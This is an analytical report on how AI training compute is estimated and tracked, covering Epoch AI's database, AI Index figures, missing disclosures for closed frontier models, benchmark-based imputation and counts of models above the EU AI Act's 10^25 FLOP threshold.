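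Two editions of Stanford's AI Index show how much the set of notable models can change. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used a copy of Epoch AI's data from March 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used one from February 2026. Their charts of notable models by type of access give these totals:

| Release year | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
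| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |

In the 2025 edition, the number of notable models appeared to have fallen by 42% from 2023 to 2024. Stanford HAI suggested larger training runs and more complex technology as possible reasons, and warned that Epoch AI may overlook models from some countries. The count for 2024 later rose by more than half, at least partly because Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models. With the later data, the fall is only 18%, so most of the apparent decline came from models that weren't in the database yet.

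The counts for 2018 to 2020 went down, which late additions can't explain. A stricter citation rule would lower them, though staff may also have reclassified models for other reasons.

The fivefold rate is much less sensitive to these rules because a model large enough to be in the top five or ten almost always meets the cost condition. It therefore counts as notable regardless of its citations. The rules mainly affect the slower trend for all notable models and the counts by year, country and company.

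### One number in several reports

A doubling time of five months and growth of 5× a year are the same rate in different units. If a newspaper quotes one from the AI Index and a think tank quotes the other from Epoch AI, their agreement shows at most that both copied the figure correctly, and it confirms nothing about training compute.

The 2025 AI Index makes the common source easy to miss. In the chapter highlights, Stanford HAI attributes the five-month doubling time to "new research" and credits Epoch AI only later, in the section on compute. The highlights apply the figure to notable models, but in Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis, compute doubled every 5.9 months for notable models and every 5.0 months for the ten largest. Stanford HAI may have used a newer estimate or rounded down. Over five years, doubling every five months gives four times as much growth as doubling every six.

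The same highlight says that training datasets double in size every eight months and the power needed for training doubles every year. Epoch AI also publishes both rates, and its researchers use the compute trend to explain the power trend. *Data on AI Models* starts with compute growth of around 4× a year and subtracts the effect of more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training runs, which leaves power growing about 2× a year. Treating the three rates as separate evidence for rapid scaling counts some of the same records more than once.

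Stanford HAI does state in the body of the report that the compute figures cover only the final training run, that some models may be missing, and that Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from test scores. In the more cautious 2026 edition, it warns that the dataset is not a census and that missing disclosures prevent a fully substantiated comparison of recent American and Chinese models. The section on compute trends shows Epoch AI's data but gives no doubling time. The chapter highlights are less careful, stating that training compute "can be estimated independently" and has continued to rise. The estimates are only partly independent of developers' disclosures, and they still come from one database.

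Research papers reuse the selection rule as well as the data. Cottier and colleagues based their trend in training costs on a database of notable models and, like Epoch AI, kept those in the top ten for compute at release. A wrong compute estimate that puts a model into the top ten or keeps one out can affect both the compute trend and the cost trend.

Forecasters then use the growth rate to predict future AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. They describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on compute trends as independent methods, and argue that the evidence is stronger because all three now point to earlier dates for human-level AI. But the methods are less independent than they suggest, since many of the experts and market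 participants have probably seen the same compute trend and adjusted their forecasts to it. Sarma and colleagues do acknowledge that all the methods have significant limitations, and they recommend that influential compute-based models be tested independently and as rigorously as climate models.

### Errors that change the growth rate

The interval around a growth rate doesn't necessarily cover errors the records share. To account for uncertain estimates, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their trend 1,000 times, each time multiplying every model's compute by a random number between ½ and 2. They drew the number separately for each model, so the errors mostly canceled out. If the estimates for recent models were all too low, this method would not widen the interval.

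Utilization could cause such an error. Suppose the true value rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 over five years, while staff assumed 0.4 throughout. Estimates made from hardware would be a third too high at the start and a fifth too low at the end. True growth would exceed recorded growth by a factor of:

(0.5 / 0.3)^(1/5) = 1.108

The records would therefore understate growth by about 11% a year, and a published rate of 5× would mean a true rate of 5.5×. If half of each year's records came from counting operations instead, the error would fall to about 5%.

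The assumed rise is plausible, since Epoch AI found that utilization grew about 1.1× a year among the 22 models for which it had data, with a 90% interval of 1.0× to 1.2×. But the actual error is probably below 11%, because staff base their assumed values on similar models from the same period, and those values should follow at least some of the rise. The drift also could not last long. Another five years at that pace would bring utilization to 0.83, well above anything developers have reported for large training runs.

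In the same analysis, Epoch AI separated compute growth since 2018 into its sources. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. For models with all three values, the product of the three grew 4.27× a year, close to the 4.17× for recorded training compute. The match is a limited check because staff calculate many of the compute figures by multiplying these same quantities. A gradual change in utilization would not show up in either rate.

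A large error in only the newest record has a different effect. Suppose training compute really grows 5× a year for five years, and the last model's estimate is ten times too low. The simplest way to measure growth is to compare the first model with the last, which spreads the whole error over five years. A fitted line also uses the models in between, so the error matters less the more models there are:

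| Method | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|
| First and last model only | 3.2× |
| Line through 6 evenly spaced models | 3.6× |
| Line through 30 | 4.6× |
| Line through 60 | 4.8× |
| Line through 60, with the last 12 all ten times too low | 3.2× |

With 60 models, one bad record barely changes the fitted line. But if the estimates for the 12 newest are all ten times too low, the fitted line does no better than the simple comparison. Adding more models doesn't help if their estimates are wrong in the same direction.

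The rule for choosing frontier models can also hide the error. At 5× a year, a model recorded at a tenth of its true compute looks like a frontier model from 17 months earlier. With that figure, it may not rank among the five or ten largest, and researchers would leave it out of the fit. The published rate might stay close to 5×, and nothing would show that one of the largest models was missing.

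## Missing compute figures for closed frontier models

Researchers can't include a model in the growth trend without a compute estimate, however large the model is. By 2026, most leading closed models, which customers can use only through services the developer controls, had no such estimate. Compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models because anyone can download them and see the number of parameters.

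### An audit of 62 systems

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) planned to forecast AI milestones by relating models' capabilities to their compute. The public records overlapped too little for this, so Costa audited the records instead. The data cover 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, up to 12 August 2026.

Costa measured capability using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures how long skilled people need for tasks such as writing and debugging code, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Donahue (2026) points out in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that this reflects task difficulty, not how long the model runs. In April 2026, Donahue put the highest horizon at about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude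 Opus 4.6.

Costa's totals imply this breakdown:

| Available data | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| All systems | 27 | 35 |

Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon. All 19 closed systems without a compute figure have a time horizon, so they are excluded from the comparison only because the compute figure is missing. They include every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

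The contrast between 19 of 27 and none of 35 probably exaggerates how complete the data on open models are. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records the planned analysis needed, and warns that the sample is not a census. Most of the compute figures also came from Epoch AI, either directly or through Our World in Data, which republishes the same series. The audit can therefore identify gaps in the shared database but not check whether its existing figures are right.

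Costa also found a shared source on the capability side. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. The squares of the sources' shares sum to 0.542, the same concentration as 1.85 equally large sources.

Tests also change over time. For seven systems that METR measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test, Costa fitted a slope of 1.206 between the logarithms of the two results. A tenfold rise under the old version therefore corresponds to a 16-fold rise under the new one, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 25. Anyone who joins the two series without adjustment could mistake part of the difference between versions for progress. Costa calculates that, with seven systems, only slope differences of about 25% or more can be detected reliably, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

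Forecasters rely on the link between compute and time horizons. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that compute and time horizons should grow at proportional rates, partly because both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, they find that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Their derivation uses overall trends, so it doesn't need a compute figure for every model. But only seven systems in Costa's sample can be used to test whether the relationship holds from one model to the next, and none came out in 2026.

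### Why the reason for a gap matters

When developers keep compute figures secret for their newest and largest models, the remaining figures aren't representative, and collecting more of them doesn't improve the average as it would if figures were missing by chance.

Suppose developers release eight models a year. Four are open and use 10^24 FLOP each, and four are closed and use 10^26 each. In the second year, every model uses five times as much compute, but the closed developers stop publishing their compute figures. The table uses the geometric mean, which averages logarithms and so suits quantities that span orders of magnitude.

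| | Each open model | Each closed model | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Second year, true | 5×10^24 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 |
| Second year, recorded | 5×10^24 | none | 5×10^24 |

The recorded average falls by half in a year when every model's compute grew fivefold. If four of the eight figures were missing at random, the average would be exactly right 51% of the time. In most other cases it would be off by a factor of 3.2, and it would be too high as often as too low. With 80 models, the typical error from random gaps would shrink to about 30%, but if all the closed models' figures were missing, the average would still be a tenth of its true value.

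Costa concludes that the missing figures are "unlikely to be ignorable", since disclosure depends on the developer, the type of access and the date. Statisticians can often correct for a group with few observations by giving those observations more weight, but none of Costa's eight closed systems with a compute figure is from 2026, so that year has no observations to weight. An analyst therefore has to assume something about the newest closed models, for example that they continued the earlier trend, and whether they did is usually what the analyst wants to find out.

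### The largest known run since Grok 4

In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The summary may lag behind the database, because it mentions 3,200 models and the field guide gives a count of 3,731. But Costa found no figure for any closed 2026 release in the sample a month earlier. On its November dashboard, Epoch AI names the largest known data center but not the largest known training run.

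Several generations of models stronger than Grok 4 had appeared by then. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Grok 4 scored 147 in an Epoch AI table with data to May 2026. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

The May table also shows which models have compute figures:

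| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | Likely |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8×10^26 | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | none | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | Speculative |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | none | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | Likely |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | February 2026 | none | Likely |
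| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | none | Likely |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | none | Likely |

Some figures may be missing only because of delays. GLM-5, for example, is open-weight, so staff could probably estimate its compute. Delay is a much less convincing explanation for Claude Opus 4, which had been out for a year. Readers can't rely on the labels to find missing figures, because GPT-5.5 is labeled "Likely" but has no compute figure.

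The largest known run is a running maximum, the highest figure among all known models released so far. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots this maximum from Epoch AI's data, with the latest observation in August 2026, and says training compute "continues to grow exponentially". If Grok 4 still held the record that month, the line had been flat for 13 months. It would have looked the same if developers had gone back to smaller runs, stayed at Grok 4's size or secretly trained models ten times larger, because a running maximum can't fall and this one includes only known models.

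Missing figures can also make growth in training compute look slower than it is. The highest known figure for a single model grew about 4.2× a year from GPT-3 (3×10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to Grok 4. Extending the calculation to September 2026, with no new record, lowers the rate to 3.2× a year, and missing figures could account for the whole difference.

Some evidence suggests that the largest training runs did shrink for a while. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used much less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that companies were investing heavily in more efficient training methods. Developers could evidently improve their models without using record amounts of compute.

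Other evidence points to a later, hidden rise. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's figure. The estimate assumes that 300 megawatts of chips, capable of about 4×10^20 8-bit operations per second, ran for three months at 40% utilization. That works out to 1.3×10^27 FLOP. If Anthropic used 16-bit numbers on H100s, the result would be about half as large and only slightly above Grok 4.

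In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model partly to large bets on pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4× a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending also covers research and serving customers, so it doesn't reveal the size of any one training run. But if Anthropic's largest run had stayed the same size for a year, its share of spending would have fallen to a quarter of what it was, or less if chips became cheaper. An undisclosed rise in the compute used for the largest runs therefore seems more likely than a lasting fall, though the size of the rise is very uncertain.

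The missing figures already limit what analysts can explain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the unusually large jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. Its author considered extra compute as a possible cause but found no reliable estimates for recent models, so couldn't tell whether Anthropic had simply used more compute than the trend predicts.

### Models held back from release

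Epoch AI dates the models in its trend by their release, which can be long after training. GPT-4, for example, came out seven months after its training ended. If training compute grows 5× a year, a seven-month delay means developers have already trained models with about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model the public can use.

A lengthening delay lowers the recorded growth rate, while a constant delay leaves it unchanged. If the delay rose steadily from zero to six months over two years, true growth of 5× a year would look like 3.3× a year.

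Developers may keep some models for internal use and never release them. The May table has a category for unreleased systems, but its entry for Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician has neither a compute figure nor a score on the capabilities index. When a closed model is on sale, outsiders can at least test it and see that its compute figure is missing. If a developer never mentions a model, the database has no row for it, and it won't appear among the gaps in an audit like Costa's.

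### What developers stopped publishing

OpenAI published the chip time for ImageGPT in 2020 but gave no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Other companies kept publishing training details for longer. Meta gave the parameter count and the amount of training data for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but its closed model Muse Spark, released in April 2026, has no compute figure in Epoch AI's May table.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are now released without training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. Without these details, neither counting operations nor the hardware method works properly for estimating training compute.

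According to Stanford HAI, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while frontier labs have stopped disclosing theirs. Models may have stopped growing, but the reported counts would also level off if the developers of the largest models were the ones that stopped disclosing them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how the models are used after release. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, so most of the improvement disappeared within a year.

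In 2025, developers scored an average of only 26% for disclosing compute. IBM and the enterprise AI company Writer raised that average by scoring 100%, while the other 11 developers averaged 12%. Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3 scored 11%, and Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 scored zero.

### Estimates with wide ranges

A model with a low disclosure score can still have a useful compute estimate. Grok 3 scored only 11%, but Epoch AI has a figure for it that should be within a factor of ten. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that outside organizations use public sources to estimate how companies divide their compute. The published finances of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai don't cover all of 2025, so Epoch AI matches their latest year of reported spending to models released about a quarter later.

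The argument for such estimates is that a wide range at least shows readers how little anyone knows, whereas a missing figure often drops out of the calculation unnoticed. In the eight-model example, suppose staff fill in the four closed models at 5×10^26 FLOP each and label them Speculative, so that each could be wrong by a factor of 31. If the errors are independent, the estimated growth in the average is 5×, with a 90% range from 2.1× to 12×. If all four figures are wrong in the same direction, the range is 0.9× to 28×. Both ranges include the true value, while leaving the figures blank gives an estimate of 0.5× with no indication of uncertainty.

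Estimates with wide uncertainty ranges are much less useful for ranking models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 3's current figure. By May 2026 it had raised the estimate to 3.8×10^26, slightly above Grok 3's. This sixfold revision is within the range for a "Likely" record, but it changed which of the two ranked higher. Grok 4's estimate ranges from 1.6×10^25 to 1.6×10^28 FLOP, so even its place as the largest known training run is doubtful. Claude Opus 4's mid-2025 estimate is missing from the May table.

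Costa wanted to study the link between compute and capability, and estimating the 19 missing compute figures would increase the number of usable systems from seven to 26. The estimates would have to come from hardware or spending, because inferring compute from test scores means assuming that link in advance.

Random errors in compute would also make that link look weaker than it is. If an analyst treats the estimates as exact, the fitted slope shrinks to this share of the true one:

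variance of true log compute / (variance of true log compute + variance of the errors)

If the models' true compute is spread evenly over two orders of magnitude and the errors don't depend on it, the analyst would find 80% of the true slope with Confident estimates, 47% with Likely ones and 29% with Speculative ones. Anyone who knows how large the errors are can correct for this, but the correction fails if the estimates share a mistake that grows over time, such as the same wrong guess about how much of each company's capacity goes to training.

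Some conclusions hold even with very rough data. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top frontier labs, and a moderate error for one company wouldn't change that. Estimates for whole companies can also set an upper limit on a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference combined. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100-equivalents. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, that many chips could perform 1.1×10^28 FLOP in three months, or 22 times Grok 4's total. OpenAI clearly had enough hardware to break Grok 4's record, but the capacity figure can't show whether it did.

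Costa proposes that developers disclose compute with uncertainty bounds. A developer could publish a range extending a factor of three in either direction without revealing its chips, model size or data, and the figure would be as precise as Epoch AI's best records. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop confidential reporting, with the results possibly published only as industry-wide totals. Totals would show a rise in companies' training compute, but not the size of the largest run.

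## The count of models above 10^25 FLOP

Researchers can count large models without exact compute figures, because they only have to decide whether each model is above or below a threshold. The most legally important threshold is 10^25 FLOP, because it determines which developers have extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI has counted 33 models at or above it, but took the compute figure directly from the developer for only one.

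### The EU threshold

The extra duties apply to developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks. If its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses such a risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

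A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP can therefore differ from the number with systemic-risk duties.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks after these powers took effect, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways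 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How Epoch AI reached 33

Epoch AI's staff searched recent releases from leading developers, top scores on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on the repository Hugging Face. They reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find large models from lesser-known developers, they looked for test scores at least as high as the lowest among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra. On two leaderboards of Chinese models they used a lower bar, and considered any model that outscored those trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. This search could miss a model that used 10^25 FLOP but performed poorly, especially one from a small developer.

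Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so staff compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better in user tests, and both companies had more computing power than Meta, so staff put both models above the threshold. They found no image generators above it.

The 33 models break down as follows:

| Basis for including the model | Models | Examples |
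|---|---|---|
| Compute published by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Calculated from parameters and training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Doubao-pro |
| Calculated from hardware and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok 2, Grok 3 |
| Calculated from training cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Imputed from benchmark scores | 7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Partly imputed, partly from other details | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 |
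| Inferred from the developer's earlier models | 3 | Inflection-2.5, Claude Opus 4 |
| Judged from performance and the developer's resources, with no figure | 8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora |

Only 11 of the 33 models have a compute figure that was published or calculated from the model's size or hardware. More than half are on the list at least partly because they perform well. Staff also found 22 models that they believe are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. If all 22 were above it, the count would be 55.

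The newest entries are Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, so the list stops around the middle of 2025. It omits Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 50 times the threshold. The true number in December 2026 must be well above 33.

Some of the count's past growth came from changes in method. In October 2024, Epoch AI wrote that "a few models" likely exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and said it had too little information to estimate compute for Claude 3 and Sora. By mid-2025 it had added both Claude 3 Opus, based on test scores, and Sora, based on judgment. If the two counts are plotted as a trend, these additions look like new training runs.

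Staff don't count variants of one model separately, but this rule is hard to apply to closed models. They think OpenAI's o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list includes one large training run three times.

### Estimating compute from test scores

Benchmark imputation means guessing a model's training compute from its test scores. It is possible because models trained with more compute generally score higher. Epoch AI's staff used four steps:

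1. They collected benchmark scores for models with known training compute and for the models they wanted to estimate.
2. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that relates training compute to the score.
3. They used each curve in reverse, to find the compute that corresponds to the score of a model with unknown compute.
4. They took the median of the results from all available benchmarks.

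The simplest sigmoid has this form, where C is training compute, m is the value of log₁₀C at which a model scores 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log₁₀C − m)))

Solving for compute gives:

log₁₀C = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k

Suppose m is 24 and k is 2. A score of 88% then corresponds to about 10^25 FLOP. Raising a model's score from 50% to 52% multiplies the compute estimate by 1.1, but raising it from 96% to 98% multiplies the estimate by 2.3. Small differences in score can therefore cause large errors in the estimate when a model scores near 100%. Taking the median across benchmarks limits the effect of one unusual benchmark, but it can't correct an error that affects all of them.

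Improvements in training methods are one cause of such an error. If a new model needs less compute than older ones to reach the same score, a curve fitted to the older models will overestimate its compute. Epoch AI reduced this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also didn't impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others, so the figure would probably have been too high.

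To test the method, staff left out models whose compute they knew, fitted the curves again and estimated the missing values. Three of the results were:

| Model left out | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

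On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that uses no information about how a developer trained the model, and better than the factor of 10 that Epoch AI allows for a "Likely" record. But the test had only seven comparisons, and the method was less successful at identifying which models were above 10^25 FLOP. In five comparisons the true compute was below that threshold, but the estimate was above it in two of them. In the remaining two comparisons, the true compute and the estimate were both above the threshold.

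Five of the seven estimates were too high, and the typical estimate was about 1.4 times the true value. This could be chance, but improving efficiency would also cause it. The imputed estimate for GPT-4.5 was too low, but Epoch AI's sixfold revision didn't change the count because both figures are above the threshold.

Staff didn't use imputation for reasoning models such as o1. These models do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate their training compute. Instead, staff reasoned that o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as good as GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one at least as good as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are imputed, so an error in the imputation would also weaken the case for including the reasoning models.

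### Estimates close to the threshold

An estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, such as the one for GPT-4's training compute, is about twice the threshold. How likely it is that the model really belongs above the threshold depends on the size of the possible error. If errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve, the chance is:

P = Φ(log₁₀(estimate / 10^25) / σ), with σ = log₁₀(f) / 1.645

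Here f is the factor that covers 90% of cases in either direction, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Epoch AI's three confidence labels have factors of 3, 10 and 31, which give these chances of exceeding 10^25 FLOP:

| Estimated FLOP | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10^25 | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2.1×10^25 | 87% | 70% | 64% |
| 5.0×10^25 | 99% | 87% | 78% |

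The mid-2025 list rates its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. If these ratings correspond to the same three factors, about 19 of the 25 models with a compute figure are probably above the threshold. Some of the 22 models that staff left out may also be above it, so the count isn't necessarily too high. If each of those 22 had a 27% chance of being above the threshold, they would make up for the six that are probably below it. Independent errors can therefore leave the total about right even when several models are misclassified.

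Errors shared across models don't balance out as independent errors do. Suppose a list contains ten imputed models at 1.6×10^25 FLOP each. With errors of the size found in Epoch AI's test, each has roughly a 70% chance of being above the threshold. If the errors are independent, about seven models will be above it, with a 92% chance that the number is between five and nine. But if the same faulty curve makes all ten estimates 2.2 times too high, each model's true compute is 7.3×10^24 FLOP, and all ten are below the threshold.

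Epoch AI's actual list is less fragile than this example. Its seven fully imputed estimates range from 1.6×10^25 to 6.4×10^25 FLOP. If all seven were 2.2 times too high, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below the threshold, GPT-4 Turbo would be exactly at it, and the other four would stay above.

### Forecasts of the count

Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest that the number of models will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148.

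Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the count from six inputs. Three determine the compute of each year's largest training run: the money invested in its hardware, the computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. The other three are the number of notable models each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of compute among models. The researchers draw the compute of each projected model from that distribution and count how many models exceed a threshold.

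In the median scenario, 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, gives 61 models by 2030. Its aggressive scenario, in which that investment reaches $1 trillion, gives 528. The 80% interval around each scenario covers only the uncertainty in chip performance per dollar, training time and the distribution of compute, so the gap between scenarios is a better guide to the total uncertainty.

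Epoch AI's median count rises sooner. Interpolating between its figures for 2028 and 2030 gives roughly 140 to 160 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, close to the upper limit of the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Different starting levels probably explain part of the gap. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* sets the largest model of 2024 at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's imputed figure for GPT-4o. Epoch AI starts from a $3 billion cluster in early 2025. At $36,000 per H100, including servers and networking, that buys about 83,000 chips, which could perform 3.6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 50% utilization.

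The starting value, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, is an imputed estimate for GPT-4o, but the calculated figure for Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, is the same. The largest model of 2024 would therefore have used at least that much compute even if the GPT-4o estimate were far too high. The starting level would change only if the estimate were too low.

Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models to estimate how compute is distributed, so they share its gaps. Epoch AI knows of at least 324 models that probably exceed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 are notable, and only 84 of those have a specific compute estimate. Its projections could therefore be too low by a factor of four or more for models far below the frontier.

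Missing compute figures are a more serious problem near the frontier. In 2023, only 44 of 70 notable base models had a compute figure. Epoch AI argues that this matters little, because extrapolating the number of models with a compute figure and the total number gives 140 and 155 models a year by 2030. That comparison doesn't account for the models' size. If the models without compute figures are mostly large closed ones, as in 2026, both forecasts could be too low near the frontier.

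The tests of the forecasts use the same records. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* compares its forecasting model with an earlier Epoch AI count of 24 AI models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI fitted its forecasting model to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new AI models in 2024, with an average error of five models across four thresholds. These checks show that the methods can extrapolate the database, but they can't reveal AI models that the database lacks. Missing figures for 2026 also make it hard to check the forecasts for that year.

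Epoch AI made one check with outside data. It added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need and found the total for 2030 implausibly high, so it reduced investment in the median scenario's largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

Even the lower projections far exceed the number of models that some of the threshold's supporters expected it to cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It also warns that pretraining compute has become a weaker guide to capability. The Commission can raise the threshold, but it would need reliable compute figures to know how many models a new one would cover.

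### What the duty to notify changes

Developers have to give the European Commission much better compute figures than outsiders can produce. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification should include the compute to two significant figures and a description of how they estimated it.

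The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgment. At that accuracy, only models with reported compute between 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP could be on the wrong side of the threshold. Six of the 25 compute figures on Epoch AI's list are in that range. For a Speculative record, the corresponding range is 3.2×10^23 to 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

The guidelines contain the same two estimation formulas that Epoch AI uses, and also count every operation equally regardless of number format. This overlap isn't surprising, because Sevilla and Heim, who worked on the 2022 paper about compute trends, co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study with two others. A flaw in these conventions would affect both Epoch AI's figures and the developers' own. But developers know their own utilization, chip numbers and parameter counts, so their estimates don't depend on Epoch AI's guesses about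 them.

The legal definition of training compute is broader than the one in Epoch AI's database. It includes fine-tuning, which Epoch AI records separately, and the compute used to generate non-public training data, even if the developer later discards some of that data. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2×10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Suppose also that the developer first used an equally large model to generate 20 trillion tokens of private data and kept a tenth of them. The forward passes that generated the data add 4×10^24 FLOP. The legal total is then 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but a count based only on the training run would leave the model out.

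The Commission may also need to check what developers report. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing compute estimates based on hardware with those based on parameters, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

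Researchers will see only part of this information. Article 52 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list could reveal models that Epoch AI had missed. It would be less useful for checking individual compute estimates, because it needn't include compute figures and the Commission can add models below the threshold or exempt some above it.

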